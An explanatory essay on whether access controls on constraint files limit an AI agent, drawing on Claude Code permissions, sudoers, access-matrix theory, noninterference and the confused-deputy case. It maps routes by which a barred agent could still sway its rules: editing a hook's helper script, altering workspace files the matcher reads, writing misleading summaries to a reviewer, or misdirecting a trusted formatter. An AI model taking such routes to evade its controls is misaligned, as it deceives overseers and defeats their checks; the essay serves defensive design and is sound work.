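# Can access controls on constraint files really bound an agent's influence over its rules?

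## What is a constraint file, and what turns it into a limit on an agent?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses its own actions and carries them out through tools that can read and write files, run commands, fetch web pages or send messages. The language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, finds tool requests in that text, runs the tools and passes the results back to the model. People who deploy agents write down what the agent may and may not do, because a mistaken or hostile action can delete data or leak a password. They commonly put these rules in a constraint file, which is a file that the agent may not edit.

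Banning an agent from editing its constraint file is an obvious precaution, since rules it could rewrite would hardly limit it. It is less clear whether the ban is enough, because a rule in a file has no effect until a program reads it and acts on it, and in many systems a person can also grant exceptions. Computer security researchers have worked on arrangements like this since the early 1970s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

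Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic builds on its model Claude, uses two kinds of rule file that constrain it in different ways. One is CLAUDE.md, a plain-text file of instructions that the harness places in front of the model at the start of a session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes this text as "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow the instructions, but this isn't guaranteed, and if two of them conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. The other kind is a settings file with permission rules. The harness enforces these rules whether or not the model tries to follow them, by not running any tool call they forbid.

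Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a user guide from June 2026, says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen. The model usually follows instructions, but it may not in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page that the model takes for an order. Write protection doesn't fix this, because the model can still disregard CLAUDE.md even if an administrator makes the file read-only. So the interesting case is the enforced rule, where a program other than the model can block a request before it takes effect.

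The best-known constraint file on Unix systems, sudoers, predates AI agents and applies to people. Unix has an administrator account, root, with rights over the whole machine. Sudo's *A Short Introduction* describes sudo as a program that lets an administrator allow certain users to run some or all commands as root or another user, while keeping a record of what they ran. The sudoers file holds the rules for this, and the Sudo manual says its main entries "specify who may run what".

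Claude Code's settings file does a similar job with three kinds of rule. By Anthropic's definitions, an allow rule lets a tool call run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call.

Sudo and Claude Code resolve conflicts between rules differently, so the same rules can have different effects. Suppose an administrator blocks every command of a cloud provider's tool and then, on the next line, allows the one command that lists stored files. Sudo applies the last matching entry in the sudoers file, even if it is less specific, so the listing command runs. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so the listing command stays blocked regardless of the order of the lines.

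### From rule text to effect

Suppose a coding agent is about to publish its changes to a shared repository, and a settings file has a rule denying that command. A lot has to work correctly for the rule to block the command.

The text has to be stored somewhere, and the program has to find it. Anthropic documents four settings files for Claude Code: one in the user's home folder, two in the project and one managed by an organization, which can also deliver its settings from a web console. An environment variable can move the home-folder location, and the choice of project files depends on where the session runs. Sudo first reads another file, sudo.conf, to determine which plugin makes its policy decisions, and a line in that file can replace the default path to sudoers. Restricting access to sudoers would therefore protect very little if sudo.conf were left open.

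The program must then load the file. By default, the sudoers plugin checks the file's owner and access mode before using it. An option turns this check off, but it is intended only for testing, according to the manual. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in a project's shared settings immediately, since they can only restrict, but it applies the allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that marks the folder as trusted. It also reloads the settings files when they change, so the rules may change during a session.

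The program then has to parse the text into rules. Claude Code's settings are strict JSON, a data format in which one stray comma invalidates the file. In an interactive session, a dialog lets the user fix the file with Claude's help, exit, or continue without the broken settings. If the user chooses the first option, the agent helps repair its own constraint file, though at the user's request. A non-interactive run shows no dialog and skips the broken file but uses the rest, unless the broken file is an organization's managed settings. A deny rule can therefore stop applying even though its text is still on the disk. Sudo discards less when it finds an error. Since version 1.9.3, its plugin has by default dropped the faulty part of the line and continued.

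After loading the rules, the harness matches them against the request. For shell commands, it splits compound commands into their parts, removes a fixed set of wrappers, and compares the remaining text, as the model wrote it, with the rule's pattern. A command that runs the same program but is written differently can fail to match. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

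A match still has to lead to a refusal. Anthropic gives the order of checks for one tool request:

1. hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs before or after a tool call and that can block it
2. deny rules
3. ask rules
4. the permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much needs approval
5. allow rules
6. a callback, a function through which the developer's own program, or a person behind it, can decide

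The deny rule in the example refuses the call at the second check, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. However, users can install an add-on, called a "mod", that answers permission checks. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

The last link in the chain is a person. If no rule had matched the command, the harness in its default mode would have shown the command and asked the person to choose an answer. The options include yes, yes for this and similar commands in future, and no. If the person chooses the second answer for a shell command, the harness writes a new allow rule into the local settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same repository. The person's answer thus becomes part of the rules at the start of the chain. Sudo, by contrast, usually requires a password to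 establish who the user is, and the administrator's consent is already in the file.

A file permission only keeps the agent from rewriting the stored text. It does not affect where the program looks for the file, whether the parser accepts it, how the matcher reads a command, or what a person answers at a prompt. We can call everything that affects whether a given request goes through the decision inputs.

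Even protected storage can be less secure than it sounds. In Claude Code, the folder that holds a project's settings is a protected path. Anthropic says that writes to protected paths are never approved automatically, except in the prompt-skipping mode and in some planning sessions. By itself, this protection makes the harness or the user review the request, but it doesn't make the operating system refuse it.

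### The matrix behind a file permission

A small example installation helps show what "may not edit" covers. An agent works on one machine under a harness. Its rules are in rules.toml (TOML is a plain-text format for settings), which the agent may read but not write. It may write freely in a folder called the workspace. In the harness, a matcher compares each tool call with rules.toml, and a hook runs a separate helper program and blocks the tool call if the helper reports a problem. A human reviewer reads the agent's summaries of its own work, decides on exceptions, and can edit rules.toml.

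The standard way to set out who may do what is an access matrix. Its definition in the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* has four parts: a set of subjects *S* (users or running programs), a set of objects *O* (files, devices, other programs), a set of operations *OP*, and a function *ops(s, o)* ⊆ *OP* that gives the operations subject *s* may perform on object *o*. Each value of the function fills one cell. For three subjects and three objects of the installation, the matrix could look like this:

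| | rules.toml | workspace | summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **agent** | read | read, write | read, write |
| **harness** | read | read, write | read |
| **reviewer** | read, write | read | read |

The ban on editing is now a precise claim about one cell, and it holds here: write ∉ *ops*(agent, rules.toml). But the agent writes the summary, the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer writes rules.toml. These facts are in three different cells of the matrix, and no cell records that they connect. The matrix lists a program's permissions, meaning what it may do directly to an object. Access-control theory distinguishes permission from authority, which covers every effect the program can cause on that object, directly or through others.

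A real machine has thousands of files and most cells are empty, so operating systems store the table by column or by row. A column stored with its object is an access control list, which makes it easy to see who can access a given file. The one for rules.toml reads "agent: read; harness: read; reviewer: read, write". A row stored with its subject is a capability list, which makes it easy to see everything a given program can access. The agent's reads "rules.toml: read; workspace: read, write; summary: read, write". *Access Control Fundamentals* notes that the systems in common use store columns. Both forms record the same permissions, though systems built around capabilities differ from the others in more than how they store them.

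The matrix can also change while the system runs. In the classic model, a subject can have the right of ownership over an object, which lets it change the other cells in that object's column. The missing "write" in the agent's cell therefore limits the agent only if it doesn't also own rules.toml. This is easy to get wrong when a coding agent runs under the account of the person who created the file.

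### What has to be trustworthy

For the ban on editing to limit the agent, more than one cell has to be right. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In the example, it includes the processor, the operating system, the harness with its parser and matcher, the hook, the helper program, and anything that can modify these. The boundary is drawn to put the agent outside the base, and a guarantee must hold no matter what anything outside the base does.

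*Access Control Fundamentals* also warns that a trustworthy administrator may still change the policy with untrustworthy software, such as a favorite text editor. It recommends letting only trusted software modify the policy, regardless of who is using it. The warning is still relevant because a text editor may now include an agent.

The classic account of what the checking machinery must be like comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists whose main worry was the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who can write programs and run them on the machine, rather than an outsider breaking in. In the second volume, Anderson explains that the term avoids arguments about motive, since the defense should be the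 same against a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk. An agent with a workspace and a command line fits the description well. It might cause harm through malice, through error or because a planted instruction misled it, and a defense that works against the malicious user doesn't depend on knowing which.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements it.

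- It must be tamperproof. If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs have become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

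The panel had evidence for its demand that the mechanism be small. In and around the Air Force, groups called "tiger teams" already tested systems by trying to break into them, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson points out that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the system's security would still be unknown. A team can miss a hole that exists, so only a mechanism small enough for people to examine completely can be shown to have none.

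Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify. Anderson adds that the same criticism held for every other commercial system on the market.

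The test also applies to the small installation with rules.toml. *Access Control Fundamentals* divides a reference monitor into a policy store, which holds the rules, an authorization module, which turns a request into a query about them, and an interface, the set of points where the monitor intercepts requests. In the installation, rules.toml is the policy store, the matcher is the core of the authorization module, and the interface is the point where the harness receives a tool call. All three must be tamperproof. Making rules.toml read-only protects the policy store, but the matcher, the hook and the hook's helper need the same protection.

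The "always invoked" requirement is harder for a harness to meet because a harness intercepts tool calls, not individual file accesses. An agent can write a script in its workspace and run it with a single call, and the script can then open any number of files without another request to the harness. Anthropic states that Claude Code's rules about reading and editing files don't apply to a script that opens files by itself. For that case, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the limits.

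A matcher that compares text with patterns could be small enough to verify. The helper might be too, depending on what it does and what other programs it calls. The reviewer doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can test in advance every answer a person might give, especially when that person's evidence is a summary the agent wrote.

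## Does being unable to edit a rule mean being unable to affect it?

Even if the ban on editing works as intended in the example installation, the agent can still affect what ends up in rules.toml, because the reviewer who edits the file relies on the agent's summaries.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), describe this as the difference between permission, which is direct, and authority, which includes effects that pass through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a computer's password file and send messages to Bob, who may not read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file without permission. His authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her cooperation.

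Permission also depends on the layer of the system. A harness may refuse every attempt by the agent's editing tool to change rules.toml, while the operating system would let a script running under the agent's account overwrite the file. The agent then lacks permission in the harness but has it in the operating system. Its authority is the same in both cases, because authority depends on what can actually happen to the file. Authority is therefore the main concern when deploying an agent, but it is also harder to determine than permission.

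Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). A user acquires information *de jure* by using a right the system grants, and *de facto* by getting it some other way, usually with help. Suppose Baker isn't allowed to read Charlie's file, but both can read and write a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. Baker still has no right to read the original, and later changes to it won't show up in the copy, but Baker has the information. If another user, Abel, can take over Baker's access to the mailbox, Abel can read the copy too, even if Charlie meant it only for Baker.

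### Bounds on what an agent can do

Miller and Shapiro point out that nobody can predict in general whether Bob will ever get permission to read the password file, since this depends on how everyone involved behaves. But one can often compute a conservative bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". An arrangement-only bound uses nothing but the current permissions and the rules for changing them. A partially behavioral bound also uses facts about how some of the programs behave, and can therefore turn some of the maybes into noes. Both kinds of bound exist for permission and for authority, which gives four answers for the example installation:

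| | From the arrangement alone | With some known behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Permission:** can the agent ever get write access to rules.toml? | maybe, if the file's owner could grant it | no, if the owner never grants it |
| **Authority:** can the agent ever affect what the rules do? | maybe, because others read what it writes | no, if none of those readers passes the influence on |

An arrangement-only bound amounts to assuming that every program is hostile and does the worst its permissions allow. Miller and Shapiro complain that the formal literature reasoned this way for thirty years. The approach errs on the safe side, but it also treats the programs people write to enforce a policy as hostile, so researchers "proved" that certain systems couldn't enforce policies that programmers had already enforced on them. Bishop and Snyder recognized the problem, calling their own assumption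 of perfect cooperation prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggest counting how many parties would have to cooperate in a transfer, since a large conspiracy is harder to organize than a small one.

For a constraint file, it seems right to make different assumptions about different components. The agent should count as hostile, for the same reason that Anderson's panel planned for a malicious user. The matcher is ordinary code, so the analysis can rely on whatever people establish by reading and testing it. Any component that nobody has examined should also count as hostile. Counting conspirators is less reassuring here than it was in 1979, because the other parties can cooperate without knowing it, as when a reviewer believes a misleading summary.

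### The agent's routes to a verdict

The matcher looks in the workspace to work out which file a tool call refers to, because agents often give a path relative to the current folder. The hook runs one of the project's own scripts as a helper program, and the agent can edit that script. The harness combines the results of the matcher and the hook into a verdict to allow or refuse the call.

Now draw an arrow from one thing to another wherever the first can write the second, or the second reads or runs the first. There is no arrow from the agent to rules.toml, and that missing arrow is all the ban on editing provides. But these routes remain:

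- **Workspace route:** agent → workspace → matcher → verdict
- **Helper route:** agent → helper program → hook → verdict
- **Reviewer route:** agent → summary → reviewer → rules.toml → matcher → verdict

The workspace and helper routes change the effect of rules.toml without changing its text. On the reviewer route, the reviewer edits the text itself, using a permission the reviewer is supposed to have.

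Bishop and Snyder's rules make this reasoning exact. Most of their paper is about who can read what, but they show that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives matching results about who can affect what. If one party can write an object that another can read, the first can potentially affect the second, and the analyst adds a dashed arrow from the first to the second. So the agent gets a dashed arrow to the reviewer through the summary. If one party can affect another that can write some object, the first can potentially affect that object, so the agent also gets a dashed arrow to rules.toml. The dashed arrows don't appear in the system's access settings because they represent possible effects, not rights.

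Bishop and Snyder also prove exactly when such a chain exists. One condition is that a chain can't contain two passive objects, such as files, in a row, because some active party has to read the first and write the second. In practice, this leaves a short list to check, namely every program and person that reads anything the agent can write. A computer can test for a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph.

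*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It defines an influence graph in which one agent can affect another if it can write a resource that the other can read. It treats direct communication between agents as running both ways, even when one only delegates a task to the other, because the returned results can carry influence back. The paper describes the result as a measure of a configuration's risk, not as evidence that data has actually flowed. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it is an arrangement-only bound on authority, so a positive answer means only that one agent may be able to affect another.

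One open route is enough for an agent to influence its rules, so whoever secures the installation has to cut every route. They can do this by removing an arrow from the route or by verifying that a component on it behaves in a way that stops the influence.

For the workspace route, the harness could accept only full paths, so the matcher would not need to consult the workspace. Alternatively, someone could verify that the matcher uses the workspace only to identify the target file, and that it always identifies the file the tool will open.

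An administrator can move the helper program to a folder that the agent can't write to, but if the helper reads a settings file in the workspace, the agent can still affect the helper and the hook by changing that file. The administrator therefore has to trace inputs backward until each one is either out of the agent's reach or part of the request itself. The tracing also has to cover trusted programs that act on the agent's behalf with their own rights, because a caller can sometimes misdirect them. A program misdirected in this way is called a confused deputy.

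The route through the reviewer is the hardest to cut. Removing the reviewer's write permission would cut it, but then nobody could approve a permanent exception. Replacing the agent's summary with the harness's log of tool calls would help, but the agent also influences the log because it chooses the tool calls. Verification, the other way to cut a route, isn't possible when the route runs through a person.

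This route may also be common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote permission rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask", so they had to make many decisions while the agent was working. They approved many actions that went beyond their original requests, and the agent never needed to edit the rules to take those actions.

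### A test for the decision

The graph suggests a working test for any installation of this kind: *the decision on a request should depend only on the request and on rules that the agent cannot influence.*

To state it more exactly, let *q* be the request, *R* the rules in force, and *x* everything else that the agent can affect, such as the workspace or the helper program. Write the verdict as *D*(*q*, *R*, *x*). The installation passes if nothing the agent does can change *R*, and if

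*D*(*q*, *R*, *x*) = *D*(*q*, *R*, *x*′)

for every request *q* and for all *x* and *x*′ that the agent can bring about. An open workspace or helper route breaks the equation, and an open reviewer route breaks the condition on *R*.

The request *q* includes the contents of whatever the agent wants to publish, even though the agent wrote them, because the verdict under a rule against publishing passwords has to depend on those contents. A verdict may also depend on earlier requests. If a rule limits an agent to ten emails a day, the verdict on the eleventh depends on the ten before it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes this sort of memory among its ten principles for agents, on the grounds that authorization is stateful. The test can count earlier requests as part of the present one where a rule refers to them, provided that the harness keeps the record and the agent can't alter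 it.

Information from outside is a harder case, because an agent is more useful if it can act on what it finds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates choices within an existing grant from changes to the grant. If a user has allowed the agent to write to a certain person, the agent may need to look up that person's address. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would disclose information to someone the user never approved. The review argues that information can guide an agent's actions without being able to expand its permissions. That fits the test, provided that any lookup that affects the verdict uses a source the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could reach Bob by changing the entry for the permitted recipient.

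*Agenra* (2026), a language and checking program for agent permissions, is built along these lines. The agent may propose tool calls, but it may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. The program aims to block forbidden calls even if the agent proposes them deliberately. The core that checks calls is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program, and its functions have such proofs. Much of the system is outside the proofs, including the translation of policies from Python, the part that dispatches calls, and the tools, which must do only what their descriptions declare. The barrier between agent and checker is also inside a single Python process, and the paper notes that it doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. So Agenra could pass the test for an agent that only proposes calls, but not for one that can run its own Python code in the same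 process as the checker.

### Comparison with noninterference

Computer security already has a well-known definition of having no influence. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system as a machine to which users give commands and from which they see outputs. Let *w* be a sequence of commands by various users, and let *out*(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after it. For a group of users *G*, let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with every command by *G* deleted. Then *G* doesn't interfere with user *u* if

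*out*(*w*, *u*) = *out*(*p*(*w*), *u*)

for every sequence *w*. In other words, *u* would see the same things if the members of *G* had never done anything.

Suppose *G* contains only the agent, and *u* is an observer who sees only the harness's verdicts. Noninterference would then require the verdicts to stay the same if we deleted everything the agent did, including its requests. No useful harness can meet this requirement, because its verdicts have to depend on what the agent asks for. A request to read a file in the workspace should get a different verdict from a request to delete the company's database.

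Goguen and Meseguer also define weaker policies. One applies noninterference only to certain commands. For example, if the commands that change the permission table have no effect unless a designated security officer gives them, only the officer controls the table. This is a stricter form of the ban on editing. Another policy, which they call channel control, lets two groups affect each other only through specified commands. The working test is close to channel control, with requests as the permitted channel.

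There is a complication, which is that an agent acts on the world only through tool calls, so everything it does begins as a request. Allowing the whole channel would therefore allow everything. The definition has to keep the present request and delete the agent's earlier actions. If *v* is an observer who sees only the latest verdict, this gives

*out*(*w*·*q*, *v*) = *out*(*p*(*w*)·*q*, *v*)

where *w*·*q* means the sequence *w* followed by the agent's request *q*. The verdict on *q* must be the same whatever the agent did beforehand, apart from any earlier requests that a rule tells the harness to count.

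This version is precise enough to prove about a real program, but it misses the agent's influence through the reviewer. Suppose the agent writes a misleading summary and the reviewer loosens a rule because of it. Deleting the agent's actions from the sequence doesn't delete the reviewer's edit, because that edit was the reviewer's own command. The loosened rule therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which holds even though the agent caused the edit.

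Current work on agents runs into the same difficulty. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting an agent's long-term memory, has a noninterference proof that leaves out the full record of what the user saw, accepted and rejected. According to the paper, displayed content can steer what a user types next, which the system then accepts as trusted input. *APPA* (2026), which controls how information flows through agents, ties each approval to one exact call so the agent can't reuse it for another. It guarantees that an authority approved each release of information and that a record exists, which the paper states is weaker than general noninterference.

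Goguen and Meseguer intend their approach to cover systems with manual components, so the proof could treat the reviewer as part of the machine. It would then need an assumption about how the reviewer responds to every possible summary.

### Can anyone compute the loss of control in advance?

Permissions change as people create files, share them and hand over ownership. It would be useful to know before making such a change whether it could eventually give the agent write access to rules.toml. Researchers call this question the safety problem. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) is the classic treatment of it.

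Their model starts from an access matrix and adds a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and then carries out a series of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating a subject or an object, and destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the user running it owns the file and then enters "read" into a friend's cell for that file.

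A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right, and safe otherwise. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since all sharing involves them. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting reliable subjects from the matrix before testing it, meaning those who could grant the right but whom the owner trusts not to. The test then checks whether the right can spread without their help.

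For systems in which every command consists of a single primitive operation, they give an algorithm that always answers correctly. Consider the shortest sequence of commands that ends in a leak. Commands can test only for the presence of rights, never for their absence, so Harrison and colleagues argue that deleting something can't help to bring about a leak. A single-operation command can't both create an object and give anyone rights to it, so one new subject is as good as many. What remains is a series of commands that each enter a new right into a cell, and there are only so many cells. With *g* rights, |*S*| subjects and |*O*| objects, the sequence needs at most

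*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1

commands. The example installation has three subjects and six objects, because subjects also count as objects. With the rights to own, read and write, the limit is 85 commands, and a program can search all sequences up to that length. There are cleverer methods than a full search if the list of commands is fixed. If the list is part of the problem, the question is NP-complete, which means that probably no method is fast in every case.

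Unfortunately, hardly any real system fits this description. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations in one command, so the paper's model of Unix falls outside the class.

For arbitrary commands, they prove that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. They do this by showing that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine writes a new symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right, based on the symbol it reads and its current state. It has long been known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

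Each tape cell becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order. The symbols and the machine's states become rights that subjects hold over themselves. If the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state *q* with its head on the second cell, the matrix looks like this:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **s1** | W | own | | |
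| **s2** | | X, *q* | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

If the machine, in state *q* and reading symbol X, must write Y, switch to state *p* and move left, the matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights *q* and X over itself. It then replaces *q* and X with Y, and adds *p* to s1's rights over itself. When the head moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at each step, so the matrix follows the machine exactly, and the right that stands for the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always determine safety could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

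If nobody can create new subjects or objects, the tape has a fixed length and the question becomes decidable. It is still PSPACE-complete, though, so any general method would probably be too slow for large systems.

### Two corrections

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in this widely cited paper. Neither overturns the main theorem, but one is directly relevant to constraint files.

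The less serious error is in the argument for single-operation commands, where deletions can matter after all. In a system with one subject that already holds a right over itself, one command that removes the right and one that enters it, nothing can leak at first because the right is already in the only cell. After a removal, entering the right again counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li give a corrected proof with a higher limit, which is 142 commands instead of 85 for the example installation. They also argue that this definition of a leak is probably not what Harrison and colleagues meant. It makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent *at the start*, and under that definition the original argument about deletions works.

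The other error is in the claim that the general test can also answer questions about one particular object. The method was to mark the object with a special right and check for leaks involving the mark. Tripunitara and Li list five flaws in it. One is that the mark disappears if somebody destroys the object and creates it again, so the test can wrongly classify the system as safe. Their example is a configuration file, which programs usually find by name and often create if it's missing. Constraint files are configuration files, so an administrator who checks the permissions on today's rules.toml may learn nothing about a new file that later takes its name.

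Tripunitara and Li also prove that the question remains undecidable for one particular subject, object and right. An example is whether a given agent can ever get write access to a given file.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Despite the theorem, people can design access-control systems that they can analyze. The theorem is often taken to mean that nobody can prove such a system safe, but Miller and Shapiro call this a misunderstanding and mention three protection systems for which researchers have shown that safety is decidable. Harrison and colleagues had tried to prevent the misunderstanding by comparing their result to the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every grammar, whether some sentence has two readings. People can still write a grammar for a particular programming language and prove that it's unambiguous. The theorem rules out a single method for deciding safety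 in every protection system, and it also shows that for some individual systems no method can decide safety.

The literature on AI agents contains similar overstatements. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, notes that predicting whether an agent will take a certain action is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. This doesn't follow, because a prediction that is impossible for arbitrary agents and inputs may be easy for an agent with few permissions. For example, we don't need to predict an agent's behavior to know that it won't send any email if it has no network connection.

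Franco and Gershenson (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They imagine an agent that runs some harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the harmless program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, as happened with the access matrix.

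Under the theorem's definition, if a program is dangerous, so is every other program that computes the same thing, however it is written. A filter that tries to recognize danger in this sense will make mistakes. But protecting rules.toml doesn't require recognizing dangerous programs. The operating system can refuse every write to the file from the agent's processes, whether or not the program is dangerous. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer limiting what programs can reach over predicting what they will do.

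### A safe answer about permission only

The take-grant model shows how much easier the safety problem becomes when the rules for changing permissions are fixed in advance. Bishop and Snyder, who build on it, describe four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over another party can acquire any right that the other party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over another party can pass on any right that it holds itself.
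- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it holds.

A right can spread only along connections made of take and grant rights, so the safety problem becomes a search for a suitable path in a graph. A computer can finish the search in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the system may create new objects without limit. But the model is rather crude, because a subject that can take from another can take every right the other holds and cannot be limited to taking only the right to read.

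More realistic models tend to be harder to analyze, but analysis is still possible. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied an American national standard in which access depends on the attributes of users and resources. They assume single-operation commands and a finite set of possible users, resources and attributes. Under these assumptions the safety problem is coNP-complete, so an algorithm can solve it, though probably not always quickly. In the worst case, the running time of their own algorithm grows roughly as 1.45 to the power of *n*, where *n* is the number of possible connections it has to consider, compared with 2 to the power of *n* for a naive search. Attributes that exclude each other, such as the roles of preparing and authorizing a paycheck, are common in real organizations and bring the algorithm close to its worst case.

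A designer can also avoid most of the problem by preventing untrusted programs from changing permissions, which *Access Control Fundamentals* calls mandatory protection.

But even a proof of safety in this sense covers only permission. In the example installation, nobody holds a take or grant right over anyone else, so the take-grant test immediately shows that the agent can never acquire write permission on rules.toml. Bishop and Snyder's test for indirect effects uses the same graph and runs just as quickly. It finds the path from the agent through the summary and the reviewer to the file, so the agent may still have authority over the file.

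The advice to delete reliable subjects before testing makes this gap easy to overlook. An administrator who trusts the reviewer not to give the agent write access would leave the reviewer out of the matrix, and the test would show no problem. But a reviewer who deserves that trust and never grants the agent any right could still loosen a rule after reading a misleading summary.

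## Can a barred agent get a trusted program to act for it?

It can if the trusted program lets its caller choose which file to work on. The classic case happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls its account of the case "nearly true" because some inessential details are different.

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A system directory called SYSX held a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

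SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

No access check had failed. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the user had authority over BILL without having permission.

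### The repairs at Tymshare

The compiler could have checked the names it received, but Hardy found no check that would work. Refusing files in other directories would have removed a useful feature. Refusing files in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and the staff would have had to update the compiler whenever they added one.

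The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, but it became wrong when the compiler later got its license for an unrelated purpose. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file. The same can happen to any helper program near a constraint file, so an administrator needs to review a helper again after giving it a new right.

Changing the operating system's rules for opening files also caused problems. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the requirements for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

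Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open STAT under its license and the debugging file under the user's rights, so an attempt to name BILL as the debugging file would fail. This fixed the original case, but Hardy objects that it didn't extend well, because some applications needed more than two authorities and programs also held rights over things other than files.

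Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. The obvious attempt is to replace the license with a list entry that lets the compiler write to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. This protects BILL, but a user can still name STAT as the place for debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite its own statistics. The access list allows the compiler to write to STAT whether it is writing for its own purposes or for the user.

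Hardy prefers to fix this with capabilities, unforgeable references that both name an object and give the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it, instead of typing the file's name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it, and so none to hand over. The compiler would use one capability for its statistics and the other for the debugging output, so it wouldn't need to check anything.

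Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. The system did not connect the file name supplied by the user with the compiler's permission to write to that file. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog on software design, gives Hardy's maxim for avoiding this: "don't separate designation from authority".

### A rules file with one trusted writer

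Suppose the administrator of the example installation allows only one program, a formatter that tidies the layout of settings files, to write to rules.toml. The agent may run the formatter on files in its workspace, and callers can name both the input and the output file. If the agent names rules.toml as the output, the formatter replaces the rules with text the agent prepared, even though the agent's cell in the access matrix contains only "read".

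A narrower access list can't prevent this, because rules.toml is in the position of STAT, as the one file the formatter is supposed to write. But the formatter could run with the agent's rights whenever the agent calls it, or it could accept only files the caller has already opened. Both repairs work because the agent can't open rules.toml for writing.

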